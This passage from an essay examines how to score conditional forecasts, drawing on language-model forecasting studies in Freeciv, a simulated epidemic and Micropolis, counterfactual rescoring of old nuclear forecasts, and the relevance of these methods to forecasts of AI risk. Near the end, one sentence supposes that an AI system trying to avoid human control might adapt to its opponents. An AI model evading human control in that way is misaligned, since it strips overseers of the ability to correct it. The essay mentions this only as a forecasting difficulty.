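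The best result came from including people's initial forecasts, even though they had since revised them. Averaging two estimates can cancel out some of their errors. If the right answer is 50% and someone says 70% at first and 40% later, the average of 55% is closer than either. Widmer and colleagues point out that the initial forecasts came after most of the analysis, so they weren't wild guesses.

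These results are weak evidence. The poster gives neither the number of teams nor any test of statistical significance. The differences are tiny. If the scores are Brier scores, an error of about four percentage points would add 0.0019 to the expected penalty. Someone who misunderstands a scenario may get all six of its questions wrong, so the 18 questions provide less evidence than 18 independent ones would. The researchers also compared ten methods, and the best of ten will usually look good partly by luck.

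### A republic and 500 gold

ForecastBench-Sim applies the same approach to language models. In the version of June 2026, Lee and colleagues used Freeciv, a free game modelled on the Civilization series. Models read a report on a game at turn 60 and forecast events at intervals up to turn 270, such as whether a civilisation would have more than 25 cities. The design allows three kinds of forecast:

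- *Unconditional*: what will happen in this game.
- *Observed condition*: what will happen given that some event occurs by itself. The researchers would find the answer by checking how often the two events go together across many games.
- *Intervention*: what will happen if the researchers change the saved game before running it on.

The June study tested only the unconditional and intervention forecasts. In one intervention, Lee and colleagues switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and in another they added 500 gold to its treasury. For all nine models, the forecast for the changed game was, on average, closer to what happened there than the original forecast. The gains ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. These gains were modest but worthwhile compared with the same models' average Brier scores on ordinary yes-or-no questions, which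 ranged from 0.220 to 0.313.

A model might change its answer just because a question contains the word "if". To test this, Lee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5, which was not one of the nine, a condition with no real content. Its Brier score barely changed, from 0.169 to 0.165. With the real condition about the republic, the score rose to 0.360, which is worse than answering 50% to everything. They conclude that Opus was responding to the condition's content.

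That much seems right, but Lee and colleagues don't say which game's outcomes they used to calculate the 0.360. If they used the unchanged game, a bad score is unsurprising, because they were scoring forecasts about a republic against a game without one. If they used the changed game, Opus forecast it very badly. The condition might still have helped, if Opus's original forecast would have scored even worse on that game, but Lee and colleagues write that the intervention "sharply degrades performance", which is hard to reconcile with the gains of the other nine models. Scoring both the original and the conditional forecast against both games would settle the matter. Without those scores, the test shows that Opus took account of the condition, but not that it did so correctly.

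Lee and colleagues call these interventions demonstrations, not a full test. They also scored each forecast against a single continuation of the game, so a good forecaster could score badly by chance.

### A thousand continuations

The version that Lee and colleagues published in November 2026 fixes the problem of luck by continuing each game 1,000 times from the same point. It also tests forecasts with an observed condition. The researchers paused eight Freeciv games, each with five computer-run civilisations, at turn 60. A model read the report and gave the chance of some later event. The researchers then revealed one fact about turns 61 to 90, such as that a civilisation had lost three cities or that two had gone to war, and asked the model for the chance again. The right answer was how often the event happened in the continuations where that fact was true.

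This allowed Lee and colleagues to calculate (q − p)² directly for 400 combinations of fact and question. They tested 24 models. The figure for the models' first answers can be derived from the other results.

| Forecast | Average squared distance from the true conditional chance |
|---|---|
| The true chance of the event, ignoring the fact | 0.015 |
| How often such events happened in the other games, ignoring the fact | 0.064 |
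| Models' answers before they learned the fact | about 0.117 |
| Models' answers after they learned it | 0.119 |

On average, learning the fact did not help the models. Seven of the 24 improved and the rest did worse. No model did as well as someone who ignored both the fact and the details of the game and used only the frequencies from other games.

Most of the models' error was there before they received the fact, so their scores don't show that they couldn't reason about conditions. A forecaster who knew the true chance of each event and ignored the fact completely would have scored 0.015. The models mainly misjudged how likely the events were in the first place. On real questions about AI, nobody can separate these two sources of error in a void forecast. If the concerned forecaster's 6.2% is wrong, they may have misjudged what C would change, or how dangerous AI is with or without C.

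The models were much better at judging the direction of a change than its size. When the fact shifted the true chance by more than five percentage points, they moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. They did worst when the fact was about the quantity they had to forecast, for example when they learned that a civilisation had lost three cities and had to forecast how many it would have later. Their answers to those questions got worse by an average of 0.053 after they learned the fact, while their answers to the others improved by 0.006. A reviewer who checks only whether a rationale gets the direction of an effect right would have passed most of these updates.

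Lee and colleagues used a simulated epidemic to test language models' forecasts of the effects of an intervention. In each of four regions with 5,000 people, a disease spread for 20 days. The models then forecast the number of new infections by day 40 and day 60, with and without a vaccination campaign on day 21 that reached 25%, 50% or 90% of the population. To find the right answers, the researchers continued each epidemic 1,000 times with each level of vaccination.

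All 23 models with complete answers did far better than a simple forecast that ignored the vaccine. Their average errors were 1.08, 0.69 and 0.34 as vaccination increased, on a scale where that forecast scored 2.86. As Lee and colleagues note, these scores combine skill at predicting the epidemic with skill at predicting the vaccine's effect on it. A model can therefore do well overall while misjudging the effect. Without vaccination, only seven of 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used no information beyond what was in the report.

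The models may also have found the vaccine question easier because textbooks explain how the vaccine works and the question stated how well it protected people. In Freeciv, losing three cities can weaken a civilisation, provoke a new alliance or make no difference. The consequences of a training pause or a deadly AI accident seem more like those of losing the cities than those of the vaccine.

Simulations can also supply the rare events that real tournaments lack. In Micropolis, an open version of the game SimCity, Lee and colleagues asked models about 940 events, including many disasters, whose chances averaged 1.5%. The models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, so every model overestimated the chances on average. Checking such small probabilities in the real world could take decades, but simulating one Micropolis city's future 1,000 times takes less than two minutes.

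Rare conditions require more continuations. Lee and colleagues used only facts that occurred in at least 100 of the 1,000 continuations, because a share calculated from a handful of them is unreliable. A condition with a 2% chance would occur in about 20, so they would need 5,000 continuations to reach about 100. That is practical, since all 8,000 Freeciv continuations in the study took 27 machines about three hours.

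Even a perfect forecaster might not get a perfect score, because the written summary given to the language models left out details of the saved game from which all 1,000 continuations began. If the saved game contains an army about to attack, war may follow in 90% of continuations even though the summary would justify only a 40% forecast. A forecaster who says 40% is then right by the evidence standard but 50 points off by the standard of chance. Lee and colleagues suggest giving models the full saved game, or varying how much of it they see, to find out how much of the error comes from the missing details.

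### Marking real forecasts against other histories

Researchers can rescore old forecasts as if events had turned out differently. Tetlock and colleagues did this with the 1988 and 1997 forecasts about nuclear weapons and borders. To choose the alternative histories for nuclear weapons, they asked colleagues in 2022 which countries could plausibly have taken a different path. Only Iran seemed at least moderately likely to have done so.

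In reality, the nuclear specialists beat the non-specialists by 0.40 standard deviations. If Iran had built a bomb between 2008 and 2022, the specialists' lead would have been 0.43. If a wider arms race had also brought nuclear weapons to Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya, the lead would have been 0.36. So the specialists did not do better just because Iran didn't build a bomb. On borders, the specialists would still have had no significant advantage if Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan had become independent.

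Nuclear war had a much larger effect. In 1997, the specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat at 5% within ten years and 11% within 25. The non-specialists said 13% and 18%. These are the average Brier scores for those forecasts:

| History | Specialists | Non-specialists |
|---|---|---|
| No nuclear war (what happened) | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| War between 2007 and 2022 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
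| War between 1997 and 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The specialists go from clear winners to losers. Tetlock and colleagues point out that this has to happen, because whoever gave the lower probability will do worse if the event occurs. This reversal doesn't show that the specialists misjudged the risk. If the chance of nuclear war had been 5% every year, there would still have been a 28% chance of 25 years without one. So we can't tell from the peaceful outcome whether the specialists were well informed or lucky.

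The exercise also changes much less than a simulation would. Tetlock and colleagues replaced one set of outcomes and left the rest of history alone, although a nuclear war in 2005 would surely have affected borders and other countries' weapons programmes. The forecasts were also unconditional, and nobody had asked the forecasters what would follow if Iran got the bomb. Rescoring can show whether a forecaster's record depends on a lucky outcome, but it can't show how well they reason about the consequences of a different outcome.

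The same study offers some evidence that coherent forecasters are more accurate. On average, people's 10-year and 25-year forecasts differed by eight percentage points from what their five-year forecasts implied, assuming a constant risk. Among people who gave a five-year risk of at least 10%, the nuclear specialists came closest to the implied figures, and they were also the more accurate group.

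Tetlock and colleagues treat this as a link between logical and accurate thinking, but the evidence for it is weak. Across both subjects, specialists and non-specialists did not differ significantly in how closely their longer forecasts matched the implied figures (p = 0.31). Nearly two-thirds of forecasts were zero, partly because the scale had no option between 0% and 10%. A person who answers zero for every period is perfectly consistent. Only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were specialists.

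### Rules that nobody knows

Tetlock and colleagues end their long-range study by recommending simulations as the way to get the true probabilities, which can't be read from a single history. In *The simulation manifesto*, Lustick and Tetlock (2021) argue for going further than games. They think people can't anticipate rare disasters such as pandemics and sneak attacks from either deep knowledge of particular countries or statistics about many countries. To prepare for these disasters, governments need well-calibrated forecasts of what each policy would do. They think the best way to get such forecasts is to refine simulations that replay history from its starting conditions, with chance and social science theories determining what happens next.

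The difficulty in simulating AI risk is that a modeller would have to guess the rules. Counting outcomes gives the right answer for Freeciv because somebody wrote the game's rules. But nobody knows how governments would respond to a deadly AI accident, or whether safety methods that work on today's systems would work on far more capable ones.

Suppose the concerned forecaster and the sceptic each built a simulator from their own beliefs about AI. After 1,000 runs in which C happened, the concerned forecaster's simulator would give a risk of about 6.2%, give or take a point or two, and the sceptic's would give about 3.37%. More runs would make both figures more precise without making either more likely to be true, so the simulators couldn't be used to score the forecasts. Building them might still be useful, because each forecaster would have to write down every assumption, and a critic could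 change one and see how much the result changed.

The objection has less force if the purpose is to find out who reasons well. Forecasters can make predictions about a simulated world without knowing its rules, much as people do about the real future. The test's value then depends on whether skill in simulations carries over to reality, which Tetlock called "the really big question" about FOCUS.

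Lee and colleagues have some evidence that skill at forecasting in simulations carries over to the real world. They asked models for a figure that the outcome should exceed only 25% of the time. The models set it too low both in Freeciv, where outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded it 55.8% of the time, and on historical records of measles in the United States, where cases 20 weeks ahead exceeded it 82.3% of the time. Models that did well in the simulations also tended to do well on two leaderboards of real-world forecasting, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.86. On a third, FRI's own ForecastBench, the correlation was only 0.37. Much of the agreement may be because more capable models do better at most things. After the researchers allowed for general capability, none of the three correlations was clearly different from zero.

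All of this evidence concerns forecasts of what really happened, so it can't show that a model that makes good conditional forecasts in Freeciv would also make them in the real world.

The choice of simulator matters too. Language models have probably read a lot about SimCity and Civilization, so a good score may partly reflect memory. Lee and colleagues propose hiding some of a simulator's rules to test whether models can work out how an unfamiliar world operates. That would be much better preparation for questions about AI. Freeciv's computer players also follow fixed rules, and in June Lee and colleagues warned that skill against them may not carry over to opponents who adapt. An AI system trying to avoid human control might adapt in this way.

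People are harder to test than language models. In a pilot for the June study, ten people answered 24 ordinary questions about two Freeciv games. Their combined forecasts were no better than giving every possible answer equal probability. They may have needed more time, since the FOCUS teams had 12 hours, plus several hours of training.

The participants in FRI's study of AI risk could take a test of this kind if they had enough time and training. Each side would forecast both branches of the same simulated worlds, with conditions as unlikely as the ones they disagree about. FRI could compare their results with their scores on real conditional questions whose unlikely conditions came true. If the people who did well in the simulations also did well on the real questions, their forecasts for conditions that were never met would deserve more trust. FRI would have to collect the real forecasts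 before anyone knows which conditions will be met.
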